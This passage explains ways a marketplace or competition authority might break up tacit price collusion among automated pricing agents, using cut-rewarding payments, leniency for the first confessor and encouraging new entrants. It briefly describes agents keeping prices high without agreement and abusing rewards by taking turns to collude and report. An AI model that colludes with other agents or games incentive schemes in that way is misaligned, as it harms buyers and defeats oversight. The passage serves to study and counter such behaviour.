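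The platform could protect them by paying sellers that charge less than the others. Each seller would pay $100 for every dollar by which its price exceeded the average of the other nine, and receive $100 for every dollar below it. If nine sellers charged $18 and one charged $15, the nine would pay about $33 each and the tenth would receive $300, exactly what it lost by cutting its price. A slightly higher rate would therefore make it profitable to be the first to cut prices. But a seller of better, more expensive batteries would have to pay every week because of its higher price. And if all ten agents kept the same price and never tried a lower one, none would pay or receive anything, so the scheme would have no effect.

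Competition authorities use a related idea when they give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues report that MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in the European truck cartel case. An agent that reached high prices without an explicit agreement may have nothing to confess. For such cases, they describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee that rewards a price cut instead. The first seller to lower its price gets a revenue guarantee that pays out only if the others retaliate. Agents could abuse such rewards by taking turns to collude and report.

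New competitors can break up a group of sellers that keeps prices high, without any finding of fault. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three companies had avoided offering cheap plans. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, they launched low-cost brands to keep their customers. A marketplace could encourage entry by lowering its fees for new sellers wherever prices look suspiciously high. If the suspicion were wrong, the existing sellers would face more competition but would not have paid a fine for something they did not do.
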